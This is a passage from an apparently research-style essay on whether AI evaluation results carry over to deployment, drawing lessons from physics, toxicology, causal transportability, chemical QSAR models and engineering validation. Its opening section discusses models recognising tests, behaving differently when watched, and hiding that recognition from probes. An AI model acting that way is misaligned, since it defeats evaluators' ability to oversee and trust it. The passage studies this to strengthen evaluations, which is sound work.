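The argument assumes a system with a lasting aim, the patience to wait and the skill to tell safe situations from dangerous ones. The experiments above mostly show changes in refusals, shortcuts and small covert acts within tests, and none shows anything as elaborate as that. The argument is still right that good behaviour in tests cannot rule out such a system, and this limit will matter more as models get better at judging their situation.

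### Limiting, reducing and measuring recognition

Present systems have limited abilities, so evaluators might be able to bound how well they can detect a test. Evaluators could ask human experts, with help from AI tools they already trust, to tell mock tests from environments where actions have real consequences. They could also train a classifier on the transcripts to do the same. If both the experts and the classifier failed, a model with no more than expert ability would probably fail too.

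This would be expensive, and the comparison isn't exact. Language models can infer a lot from small details of text, and might use that skill to decide where to look for further clues, but the classifier would only have access to what the human experts had chosen to explore. The method also offers no assurance about systems that are much more capable than the experts.

Another response is to use more natural test material. Anthropic did this with Petri, a tool in which one model tests another in simulated scenarios. Across ten models, rewriting implausible scenarios made the models less likely to recognise the tests, and so did adding a classifier that checks for realism. Replaying real conversations goes further, and GPT-5.2 classed the simulated continuations as tests no more often than real ones. But newer models notice more. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that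 seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that even a replay is a test.

Evaluators can also accept that models will recognise some tests, and measure how much this changes the models' behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues set out a procedure in which an auditor states the claim precisely, builds contexts that resemble ordinary use, and has independent raters try to tell them from the test. The auditor then runs the same tasks in both contexts, estimates the difference in behaviour, and removes suspected clues one at a time to see which ones affect it. So far, they have applied the procedure only to published incidents, without new measurements.

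The result depends on who decides what ordinary use looks like. If only the developer decides, the auditor may confirm a comparison chosen to give a small differential. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want outsiders to be able to contest the choice. Apollo Research (2026) adds that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. Evidence from internals has limits, but outsiders can't examine it without access.

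Developers could instead try to stop models from recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists two ways to do this: limiting how much models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing recognition directly. Santos-Grueiro tested a form of suppression by penalising models during training when a probe could detect from their activations whether they were being tested. This reduced several kinds of misbehaviour that depended on whether the model was being tested, with no measurable loss of usefulness.

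In some cases, though, the misbehaviour stopped while the probe could still detect the regime, and in others it came back as the penalty increased. A failed probe doesn't prove the information is gone, since a different probe might still find it. Penalising remarks about tests would be riskier still, because a model could stop making them and still behave differently when tested.

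## How did physicists find out where their theories hold?

Physicists often use a theory in conditions where nobody has tested it, and for some theories they can say in advance how large the error will be. For example, an engineer who uses Newton's laws to plot a new satellite's path knows before launch roughly how wrong the answer will be. Physicists can therefore give numerical limits for the conditions where such a theory holds. They found these limits in several ways, some of which are much more informative than others about untested conditions.

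### Established theories

Rohrlich and Hardin (1983), in *Established Theories*, call a mature theory "established" once scientists know its limits of validity. In their view, those limits protect it from being falsified by a later theory that supersedes it. The limits also give a definite meaning to calling an old theory approximately true, since scientists can say how large its errors are and where they occur. Rohrlich and Hardin were partly answering the philosopher Larry Laudan, whose *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* had attacked the idea that earlier theories survive as limiting cases of later ones.

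Physicists usually learn a theory's limits from the theory that comes after it. Newtonian mechanics was mature long before anyone knew its limits, so by Rohrlich and Hardin's definition it became established only when relativity and quantum mechanics replaced it. Physicists trusted it most before they knew where it would fail. Dieks (2024), in *Continuity and discontinuity in theory change*, recalls that it once seemed absurd to doubt the theory, and that many people hoped to derive the foundations of other sciences from it.

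The philosopher Heinz Post turned the relation between old and new theories into a rule. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, writes it as

S* = T(L|Q)

Here S* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory, L is the new theory, Q is a condition that restricts L, and T translates the new vocabulary into the old. For Newtonian mechanics and special relativity, Q is that speeds are low compared with the speed of light. In such a case, Q also describes where the old theory is valid.

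Hartmann doubts that the rule holds strictly. Post conceded that the successful part of an old theory may look smaller in light of the new one, so physicists can lose results they thought were secure. He also found one apparent counterexample, quantum mechanics, which doesn't strictly reduce to classical mechanics. Post took this as a fault in quantum mechanics, but most physicists would sooner give up the rule. Hartmann suspects that no single interesting principle covers every way one theory replaces another, so a new theory may not always show clearly where the old one holds.

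### Diamond and the heat capacity of solids

Physicists sometimes find a theory's limit by measurement, long before they have a theory to replace it. In 1819 Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit reported that the solid elements they had measured all needed about the same amount of heat per atom to warm by one degree, roughly 25 joules for a mole of atoms (about 6 × 10²³). Classical physics later explained why. Each atom in a solid can vibrate in three directions, and the vibration in each direction has an average energy of kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The energy of a mole is therefore 3RT, where R is the gas constant, so its heat capacity is 3R, or 24.9 joules per degree.

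Diamond needs only about 6 joules at room temperature. Chemists knew by the 1840s that it didn't fit the rule, and in the 1870s Heinrich Weber found that its heat capacity roughly triples between 0 and 200 °C, so the rule fails less badly at higher temperatures. These measurements didn't show which property of diamond made the rule fail, so they gave chemists little help in predicting whether it would hold for an element nobody had measured yet.

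Albert Einstein proposed an answer in 1907. He assumed that an atom vibrating at frequency ν can take up energy only in steps of hν, where h is Planck's constant. Each solid then has a characteristic temperature θ = hν/k, at which kT equals one step. The average energy per direction is no longer kT but kθ/(e^(θ/T) − 1), and the heat capacity per mole becomes

C = 3R · x²eˣ / (eˣ − 1)², where x = θ/T

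At high temperatures the energy steps are small compared with kT, and the formula gives the classical heat capacity of 3R per mole. At low temperatures most atoms can't take up even one step, so the solid absorbs very little heat. For diamond, θ (the step size divided by k) is about 1,320 K.

| Temperature | θ/T for diamond | Share of the classical value |
|---|---|---|
| 273 K (0 °C) | 4.84 | 19% |
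| 298 K (room temperature) | 4.43 | 24% |
| 473 K (200 °C) | 2.79 | 54% |
| 1,000 K | 1.32 | 87% |

The value of θ comes from fitting the formula to measurements on diamond, so agreement at one temperature proves little. But a single value reproduces the tripling that Weber found. The model also explains why diamond is unusual. Its atoms are light and its bonds are stiff, so the atoms vibrate fast and θ is high. Lead has heavy atoms and soft bonds, so its θ is below 100 K and it has over 99% of the classical heat capacity at room temperature.

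With this explanation, physicists could use a single variable, T/θ, instead of a list of exceptions. When T is well above θ, the formula is close to 3R(1 − (θ/T)²/12), so the old rule is right to within 1% if the temperature is at least 2.9 times θ. A physicist can estimate θ from a solid's stiffness and the mass of its atoms, and so predict the temperatures at which the rule will fail for a material whose heat capacity nobody has measured.

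Einstein's model also fails near absolute zero. It treats each atom as vibrating independently, and it predicts a heat capacity that falls much too fast at these temperatures, as measurements showed within a few years. In 1912 Peter Debye accounted for atoms vibrating together and obtained a heat capacity that falls with the cube of the temperature, matching the measurements.

### Error terms from a deeper theory

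If physicists already have the deeper theory, they can calculate the older theory's error directly. Newtonian mechanics gives a body of mass m and speed v a kinetic energy of ½mv². Special relativity gives

K = mc² [1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1] = ½mv² [1 + ¾(v/c)² + ⅝(v/c)⁴ + …]

where c is the speed of light. The Newtonian value is therefore too low by a fraction of about ¾(v/c)². For a satellite moving at 7.8 kilometres per second, that is about 5 parts in 10 billion. The error reaches 1% at around 35,000 kilometres per second. At half the speed of light, the first error term suggests that the true energy is 19% above the Newtonian value, but the real figure is 24%, so the estimate of the error also has a limited range.

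The error depends only on speed, so nobody has to test the formula on each new satellite. Knowing this is much more useful than having a table of measured exceptions. The result still depends on relativity being correct, but physicists have tested relativity at far higher speeds than any satellite reaches.

How much error is acceptable depends on the purpose. A clock on a navigation satellite runs slow because of its speed by about 7 millionths of a second per day. Nobody would notice this on a wristwatch, but light travels 2 kilometres in that time, and satellite navigation works by timing radio signals. (Gravity has a larger effect in the opposite direction.)

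The size of the error also depends on which quantity physicists calculate. *Small-r realism* (2026), a chapter on what it means to believe a scientific theory, gives the example of the Newtonian rule for adding velocities, which fails at speeds close to that of light. Yet the rule gives nearly the right answer for stellar aberration, the small shift in a star's apparent direction caused by the Earth's motion, even though starlight moves at the speed of light. "Speeds well below that of light" is a useful summary of where Newtonian mechanics works, but it isn't exact for every quantity.

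Equations for fluids have a limit of a different kind. The Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use for air and water, treat a fluid as continuous. Air actually consists of molecules, which at sea level travel about 70 nanometres on average between collisions. The equations describe averages over many molecules, and they work if the flow changes little over the distance that a molecule travels between collisions. The relevant quantity is the Knudsen number,

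Kn = λ/L

where λ is the average distance between collisions (the mean free path) and L is the size of the system. For air in a channel 1 millimetre wide, Kn is about 0.00007. In a gap of 100 nanometres it is about 0.7, and a typical molecule crosses most of the gap without hitting another.

The kinetic theory of gases, which describes the molecules statistically, yields the fluid equations as the first terms of a series in Kn. Engineers usually trust the fluid equations when Kn is below about 0.01. Between 0.01 and 0.1 they add a correction for gas slipping along the walls, and above 0.1 they need a more detailed molecular calculation.

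Because the limit is a ratio, objects of very different sizes can reach it. About 100 kilometres above the ground, the air is so thin that the mean free path is over 10 centimetres. A spacecraft 1 metre wide then has about the same Knudsen number as a device half a micrometre wide at sea level. Someone who tested the equations only at sea level might conclude that they always work for objects a metre across.

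L has to be the distance over which the flow changes, which can be much shorter than the object moving through it. In front of a supersonic aircraft, the air's pressure and speed change sharply across a shock wave only a few mean free paths thick. The equations can therefore be inaccurate inside the shock, even though the aircraft is many metres long.

### Effective theories and their built-in limits

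Physicists got the error terms for kinetic energy and fluids from theories they already had. They have no successors to their deepest theories that could supply such terms. But some physicists and philosophers argue that certain theories, called effective theories, contain information about where they will fail.

The main examples are quantum field theories, which describe particles and forces as excitations of fields that fill space. To predict how two particles scatter, physicists add up contributions from every possible intermediate state. Some of these states have arbitrarily high energies, where nobody knows the right physics, and including them often gives an infinite answer. Physicists therefore leave out all states above some energy Λ, called the cutoff, and account for their effects by adding every further interaction that the theory's symmetries permit. Each added interaction has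 a coefficient that experiments have to determine.

Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, illustrates this with the potential energy of a simple field φ:

V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

The terms with Λ in the denominator matter less as the energy falls. If the coefficients are of order one, a term with 1/Λ² contributes roughly (E/Λ)² at energy E, or one part in 10,000 when E is a hundredth of Λ. As E approaches Λ, all of the infinitely many terms become important. No finite set of measurements could then fix all the coefficients, so the theory loses its predictive power.

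Low-energy measurements were enough to estimate where Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of radioactive beta decay would fail. The theory treats the decay as an interaction of four particles at a single point. The measured strength of that interaction implies that the theory must break down at energies of the order of 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV). In the 1980s physicists found the particles that carry the force, and their masses correspond to about 0.8 and 0.9 × 10¹¹ eV.

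Carroll applies the idea to what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Colliders have explored particle interactions up to about 10¹¹ eV. Chemical reactions typically involve a few eV, and a proton in a speeding bullet has about 0.01 eV of kinetic energy. Even if we include nuclear reactions in the Sun and add a safety margin, everyday life involves no more than about 10⁹ eV per particle. Carroll argues that the theory should therefore hold for everyday matter, including arrangements that nobody has tested.

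Unknown particles or forces could still undermine this conclusion, so Carroll argues against them separately. If a new particle can scatter off an electron, a principle called crossing symmetry implies that electrons and their antiparticles can annihilate to produce it, at a related rate. Colliders would then have found signs of it. Measurements of how a particle called the Z boson decays imply 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino or similar light particle, and physicists know of three. This rules out another particle of less than half the Z's mass that interacts with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos themselves barely matter, because only about one of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime interacts with an atom in the body. Heavier particles could exist, but they must be short-lived, very rare or very weakly interacting. Other experiments show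 that any new force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity.

Carroll says he has good reasons for this conclusion, not a proof. Much of his case consists of ordinary experimental limits. He uses the theory's structure mainly to identify energy per particle as the variable that matters, which connects collider experiments to bullets and brains.

He contrasts this with Newtonian gravity. Before Einstein, astronomers could confirm the inverse-square law for the planets, but they could not tell from the law when it would fail. It might have failed where gravity was very strong or very weak, at high speeds, for antimatter, or for systems spinning in a particular direction.

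### A version of Newtonian gravity with a limit

Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, analyses what makes a limit built-in. A theory's empirical limits are extrinsic if scientists can discover them only by testing it in the conditions where it fails. They are intrinsic if the theory's mathematical structure shows where it is likely to fail before anyone tests it there. Newton's original law has only extrinsic limits, but Rivat shows that physicists could have built a version with an intrinsic one, even without knowing about relativity. They would multiply Newton's acceleration by a series of corrections:

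a = −(Gm/r²) · [1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + a₃(r₀/r)³ + …]

Here m is the mass of the attracting body, r the distance from it, G the gravitational constant, r₀ a new length and a₁, a₂, a₃ unknown numbers. When r is much larger than r₀, the corrections are tiny and adding more of them hardly changes the prediction, but near r₀ they all become large. This pattern persists however many terms physicists include, and Rivat takes it to be characteristic of an effective theory.

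Physicists later learned from general relativity that r₀ is the Schwarzschild radius, 2Gm/c², the radius to which a body would have to shrink to become a black hole. For the Sun this is about 3 kilometres.

No one could have calculated that length from Newton's theory alone. The product Gm has units of length cubed over time squared, so getting a length from it means dividing by the square of a speed, and Newtonian gravity contains no special speed. As Rivat points out, defining the limit would have meant adding a new constant, and so changing the theory.

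Even with the series, physicists need measurements and an assumption about its coefficients to find r₀. Suppose astronomers measured an attraction one part in a million stronger than Newton's law gives at some distance r. The first correction, a₁r₀/r, would then be 10⁻⁶. If a₁ is 1, r₀ is a millionth of r, but if a₁ is 0.01, r₀ is a hundred times larger. Rivat acknowledges that physicists usually have to assume coefficients of order one to estimate where an effective theory fails.

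This assumption is a form of what physicists call naturalness. Franklin (2018), in *Whence the Effectiveness of Effective Field Theories?*, uses the term for a related property. A theory is natural in his sense if its low-energy parameters are insensitive to changes in its high-energy parameters. He contrasts this with renormalisability, which means that physicists can absorb all the effects of high-energy processes on low-energy results by adjusting a finite number of the theory's parameters. A theory with a finite cutoff usually isn't renormalisable in this strict sense, but for any chosen accuracy at low energies, a finite number of corrections may still be enough.

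Franklin argues that renormalisability explains why effective theories predict so well while leaving out so much, and that a theory can be unnatural and still work. If he is right, physicists can have good reason to trust a theory at low energies without being able to say where it will fail. Predicting where it will fail requires a further assumption about the theory's coefficients.

### Neptune and Mercury

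The history of Newtonian gravity, however, suggests that physicists don't generally know where their theories stop working.

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. One possible explanation was that Newton's law failed so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead assumed that the law was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated.

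In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun was moving slightly faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. He again proposed unseen matter, and astronomers searched for decades for a planet they called Vulcan, which does not exist. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the discrepancy, which is about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

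The Sun's Schwarzschild radius makes it easy to tell the two cases apart now. General relativity turns an orbit of average radius a and eccentricity e by an extra angle, in radians per orbit, of

3πr₀ / [a(1 − e²)]

For Mercury this is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, which adds up to the 43 arcseconds over 415 orbits per century. At Uranus, r₀/r is about fifty times smaller and each orbit takes 84 years, so relativity couldn't have caused the errors that led to Neptune. But Le Verrier had no value for r₀. Both planets had disagreed with his calculations, and his method had worked for Uranus, so it was reasonable to try it again for Mercury.

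When a measurement deviates from a prediction, either the law or an assumption about the system is wrong. Astronomers still face this choice with stars far from the centres of galaxies, which orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most physicists infer unseen dark matter, much as astronomers once inferred an unseen planet, Neptune, from the orbit of Uranus. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom suggested instead that the law itself changes where gravity is extremely weak. Carroll cites this as a way Newtonian gravity could conceivably have failed.

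Knowing that Newtonian gravity fails when gravity is strong does not settle that question. The same problem arises with the electron in a hydrogen atom. It moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light, so relativity changes its kinetic energy by only about 0.004%. Newtonian mechanics still fails to describe the atom, because a classical electron would radiate away its energy and spiral into the nucleus in about a hundred-billionth of a second. Atoms need quantum mechanics, and a physicist who knew only the error formula for high speeds could not have learned this from it.

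Success inside the tested range can also mislead. Hartmann mentions Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, which gave the same energies for hydrogen as the later quantum theory although it rested on quite different assumptions. The model failed for helium, the next element. Physicists couldn't tell from its success with hydrogen how far it would extend.

*Small-r realism* uses such cases against the claim that successful theories are "approximately true". A cautious nineteenth-century physicist might well have said this of Newtonian mechanics, but would not have known which of its claims to qualify. Rohrlich and Hardin can reply that the phrase becomes precise once physicists know a theory's limits. Both points are sound, but that later precision does not help a physicist who relies on the theory before its limits are known.

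Physicists still needn't expect their best-tested theories to fail tomorrow. *Small-r realism* compares confidence in science with a 20-year-old's daily assumption that today will not be their last. Someone who lives to the average life expectancy will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. This is a strong argument for trusting a theory in conditions where it has been tested many times, but a much weaker one in new conditions, because the past successes may have depended on something that has changed.

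### Can physicists trust a built-in limit?

The most direct evidence against built-in limits comes from the Standard Model. The Higgs boson has a mass of about 1.25 × 10¹¹ eV. In an effective theory with natural coefficients, a mass of that kind should be close to the cutoff, the energy where the theory stops holding. Physicists therefore expected new particles at around 10¹² eV, or at most around 10¹⁵ eV on looser versions of the assumption. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have covered the lower part of this range and found none. But precise experiments agree so well with the Standard Model, without any correction terms, that the same style of reasoning also puts the cutoff far above 10¹⁵ eV, which conflicts with the estimate from the Higgs mass.

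This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to calculate from the theory the energy at which it breaks down. It does little to weaken Carroll's main claim, because the Standard Model has turned out to hold over a wider range than expected. Carroll also sets his cutoff at an energy that experiments have already explored, and uses the framework only to identify energy per particle as the variable that matters.

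Whether energy is the only variable that matters depends on the framework's assumptions. Carroll relies on an argument by the physicist Steven Weinberg that any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it meets four conditions. The theory must obey quantum mechanics, obey the symmetry of special relativity, not let widely separated experiments affect each other, and have particle-like excitations at low energies. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

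In *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, Weinberg concedes that his argument rests on perturbation theory, which treats interactions as small corrections, and that the theorem in its strongest form has at least one counterexample. But he thinks these objections count only against the idea that the final theory of nature is a quantum field theory. He still considers it very likely that a theory meeting the conditions will look like a quantum field theory at low energies. Carroll adds that the explicit arguments don't cover strong fields such as those near black holes, which he excludes from everyday life.

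*Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) describes an objection by the philosopher Laura Ruetsche. To show that low-energy results are stable, physicists vary the high-energy theory and check that little changes. But they vary it only within a space of quantum field theories. The true successor may lie outside that space, and the check does not establish that the results are stable there.

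Rivat argues, in partial reply, that physicists can represent the large-distance effects of any new physics by adding correction terms to the old theory, and that those terms shrink as the distance grows. He admits that this falls well short of a guarantee, and that critics may doubt whether such terms can capture everything relevant. The doubt is reasonable because every correction in Rivat's series for gravity fades with distance, so the series can't represent a law like Milgrom's, which departs further from Newton's as gravity weakens. Physicists could add terms of another kind, but only if someone had thought of that possibility.

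Gravity may also rule out some quantum field theories that pass the usual checks. *Spacetime emergence* (2024) discusses the "swampland" programme in quantum gravity, which investigates whether some theories that look acceptable at low energies could not be part of any complete theory that includes gravity. This is still a research programme, and it threatens speculative theories more than those with strong experimental support.

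The argument is also limited because few theories have the structure it needs. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) points out that many scientific theories, including the theory of evolution and Newtonian mechanics in its original form, don't fit the framework of effective field theory. Rivat emphasises that fluid dynamics and gravity can be put into a similar form, but to do this physicists need to know which quantity to expand in and which symmetries to preserve.

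In *Scientific Theory and Possibility*, Baron, Le Bihan and Read define an effective law much more broadly, as a regularity that holds in one specified domain and breaks down in another. Newtonian gravity qualifies because it is accurate where gravity is weak and speeds are low, and they are confident that new data won't overturn this. They think the definition extends to other sciences, such as biology. They acknowledge the objection that scientists may need some reason beyond a law's good record in a domain to believe it is robust there. Their definition covers far more theories than Carroll's argument does, but it has no equivalent of the cutoff, so scientists who use it still have to find the boundaries of each domain by experiment or from a deeper theory.

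## How do applied fields decide where a tested result holds?

Physicists can sometimes use a deeper theory to work out where an older one holds. Toxicologists, doctors and engineers seldom have such a theory, but they still have to decide whether a result from rats applies to people, or whether a simulation checked against one engine can be trusted for another.

### The extrapolator's circle

A toxicologist gives a chemical to rats to learn whether it causes cancer in people. The result applies to people only if rats and people are alike in the ways that matter. But checking this seems to require knowing how the chemical acts in people, and a toxicologist who already knew that wouldn't need the rat test. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem, called the extrapolator's circle, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

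*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a schematic example. In one population, X causes Z, which causes Y. To find out whether X also causes Y in a second population, a researcher checks that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. That check settles the question without any evidence from the first population.

A method of extrapolation therefore has to work with limited information about the target population and allow for some differences between it and the tested one, since no two populations are exactly alike. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, treats these as the two basic challenges for any account of extrapolation.

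Steel proposes comparative process tracing. Investigators first work out each stage of the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human mechanism only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. If every effect has to pass through one late stage, a bottleneck, they can often skip the earlier stages, because an earlier difference matters only if it changes what happens at the bottleneck.

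Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould on spoiled food. It is much more carcinogenic in rats than in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers therefore wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice detoxified the product of the first very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, this product attached to DNA, and the cells had unusually many mutations of one kind. Human cells in the laboratory showed the same mutations. Steel concludes that the rat is the better model for humans.

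This conclusion covers whether aflatoxin causes cancer in humans, but not how much cancer it causes. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), a review of Steel's book, sets out the theorem behind it. If X promotes Y in the animal, and the different routes from X to Y don't work against each other, then X also promotes Y in humans as long as the mechanism is intact in any of them. The theorem gives the same answer whether the mechanism is intact in 1% of humans or 90%, so it can't support a claim about a rate.

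### Does comparing mechanisms escape the circle?

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that knowledge of mechanisms doesn't solve that problem. To apply the results of a rat study to people, researchers needed human studies to show that the first and second phases of metabolism were similar in both species. Howick and colleagues say those human studies made the rat study redundant.

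That seems too strong. Human cells in a dish can show a mutation but not a tumour, and nobody may ethically feed people aflatoxin to test for one. The rat studies supplied the evidence on tumours. Howick and colleagues themselves criticise one of the human studies for using only blood samples and measuring no clinical outcomes, which suggests that the human evidence was insufficient by itself.

Their doubts about bottlenecks are harder to answer, because a drug may trigger another mechanism that bypasses the stage investigators chose to compare. Doctors once gave certain patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, expecting this to reduce sudden deaths. In a randomised trial, 4.5% of patients given one of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on placebo.

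*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes a similar failure between species. TGN1412 was an antibody that activated a receptor on immune cells. The part of the receptor outside the cell is identical in humans and the monkeys used for testing. Yet six volunteers given one five-hundredth of the dose that had caused no harm in monkeys suffered a catastrophic immune reaction. A later explanation is that the human cells driving the reaction carry the receptor, while the equivalent monkey cells don't. Humans would then have a further way of responding to the drug, which comparing the receptor itself could not reveal.

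One partial remedy is to test several dissimilar species and investigate any exception. The first statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, had almost no effect in rats, and the company developing it nearly abandoned it. Akira Endo, who discovered the drug, found that rat livers compensated by making more of the enzyme it blocked. This suggested that the drug would work in species without that response, and it did in dogs and monkeys.

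Understanding mechanisms can also give people reason to doubt that a result will carry over. The drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed a number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have reduced liver function, so Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected the danger. It is much harder to show that a result will carry over, because that requires ruling out every difference that could matter, while a single relevant difference is enough to justify a warning.

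Khosrowi also raises an objection about timing. People had already eaten aflatoxin and developed cancer, and researchers were looking for the cause. A policymaker usually wants to predict the effect of something nobody has done yet. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a second region has never had free nets. Records from the second region can't show whether people there would hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. Handing out nets there would answer the question directly, but it would again make the first region's trial redundant.

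Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking people how they would use a net. Their answers may be unreliable, but they are better than no evidence. An evaluator testing an unreleased AI model also has to make a prediction, but can test the same system that people will later use. The remaining uncertainty is how new conditions will change its behaviour.

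### Transportability

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when an effect measured in one population can be carried over to another, and by what formula. In *External Validity* (2014), they observe that researchers usually list "threats" to generalisation but rarely state the assumptions that would permit it. Listing threats looks prudent and invites less criticism than stating an assumption.

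In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the same treatment in New York, where people are older. Let x be the treatment, y the outcome and z a person's age group. Write do(x) for setting the treatment, as a trial does, to distinguish it from observing who happens to take it. P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. The transport formula is

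P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z), summed over age groups z

The first factor comes from the trial, and the second requires only a census of New York. Suppose 80% of treated people under 50 recover, and 40% of those over 50. If a quarter of people in Los Angeles are over 50, treating everyone there would give a recovery rate of 70%. If half of New Yorkers are over 50, the rate there would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. Repeating the calculation for untreated New Yorkers and subtracting their recovery rate from 60% gives the effect of the treatment in New York.

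The arithmetic is the same as for reweighting a benchmark score. Pearl and Bareinboim contribute a way to determine whether it is valid. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then add a marker, S, pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. In the example, S points to age. It doesn't point to recovery, because we assume that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Roughly, the formula is valid if, once the treatment is set and z is known, S gives no further information about the outcome. If S points to every variable, no result from one population can be transferred to the other.

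The choice of z matters a great deal. Suppose nobody recorded age, but both cities recorded language skill, which improves with age and has no effect on recovery. In Los Angeles, 20% of younger people and 80% of older people have high skill, which makes 35% overall. In New York the figure is 50%. There are at least two possible reasons:

| | Over 50 | High language skill | Recover if everyone is treated |
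|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 25% | 35% | 70% |
| New York, if people there are older | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| New York, if young people there learn earlier | 25% | 50% | 70% |

The trial in Los Angeles would find that 57% of treated people with high skill recover, compared with 77% of other treated people. Weighting these rates equally for New York gives 67%, which is wrong in both cases. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from data on skill, however many people they survey. They need to know why the cities differ, so Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability causal rather than statistical.

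The formula also changes if the treatment affects z. Suppose z is cholesterol after taking a drug, and the drug lowers cholesterol by a different amount in the new population. The weights must then come from the distribution of cholesterol among people there who take the drug, P*(z | x), and this works only if nothing else influences both drug-taking and cholesterol. Similarly, session length depends partly on the model, so an evaluator who reweights a new model's score by session length could get the wrong weights from the old model's logs.

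Khosrowi argues that reweighting can run into the extrapolator's circle as well. Extra teaching might help pupils in one place and hurt them in another, where classmates mock those who need it. Counting how many pupils get extra teaching doesn't reveal this. A researcher could check by running an experiment in the second place, but that would measure the effect directly and make extrapolation unnecessary. The worry is realistic. A nutrition programme succeeded in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but Howick and colleagues recount that a similar one in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Families in Bangladesh often used the food to replace meals or gave it to other family members, and the mothers the programme taught often didn't decide what their children ate. Adjusting for the children's ages or weights would not have predicted the difference.

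Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method depends on knowing where the populations may differ. The method is useful in practice because it makes that assumption explicit enough to dispute. A critic can point to a missing S and explain why it belongs there, whereas a general warning that "results may not generalise" is too vague to check.

### Chemicals outside the range

Companies ask regulators to accept predicted toxicities for chemicals that nobody has tested. The predictions often come from a quantitative structure–activity relationship, or QSAR, a formula that estimates a chemical's effects from its structure and properties. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, agreed on five principles for judging such models. A QSAR should have a defined endpoint (the effect it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable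 measures of fit and predictive accuracy, and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation.

The domain of applicability is a range of validity under another name. The simplest way to draw it is to take the lowest and highest value of each property among the chemicals used to build the model. Another common method uses leverage, which measures how far a new chemical lies from those chemicals. For a straight-line model with one property x and n training chemicals, it is

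h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of x. A usual warning level is three times the number of fitted parameters divided by n, which here is 6/n. Substituting this for h puts the boundary at √5, or about 2.2, standard deviations from the average. That boundary is a convention. It marks where the data become thin, and the formula may still be accurate beyond it or already wrong inside it.

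Toxicity to fish shows why the OECD also asks about mechanisms. Many industrial chemicals poison fish by building up in cell membranes, so their toxicity rises steadily with how much better they dissolve in oil than in water. A line fitted to such chemicals predicts the toxicity of others of the same type well. Acrolein, a small reactive molecule, has an ordinary value on this scale and so would pass a check on the range of x. But it attacks proteins directly and kills fish at concentrations thousands of times lower than the line predicts. A chemist who knows why the line works would exclude reactive molecules before testing any. The relationship also stops being linear for very oily chemicals, which hardly dissolve in water at all.

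The words "if possible" mean that a model without a known mechanism can still be acceptable, but the domain requirement has no such exemption. Under REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, a company may use a QSAR prediction in place of a test only if the substance falls within the model's domain, the model is scientifically valid, the result is adequate for the regulatory purpose, and the company documents the method. A prediction for a substance outside the domain may count as supporting evidence alongside other data, but it can't replace the test by itself.

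### Where engineers validated a simulation, and where they use it

Engineers who simulate a bridge or an engine distinguish the conditions in which they have compared the simulation with experiments (the validation domain) from those in which they intend to use it (the application domain). William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano, who worked on simulation at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described how the application domain may lie inside the validation domain, partly overlap it, or lie outside it. It commonly lies outside for severe accidents, which nobody can stage at full scale.

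V&V 20, a standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for simulations of fluids and heat, shows how much work goes into a single comparison. Let S be the simulated value and D the measured one. The difference E = S − D includes the error of the model itself, but also errors from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. If these are independent, their combined uncertainty is

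u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

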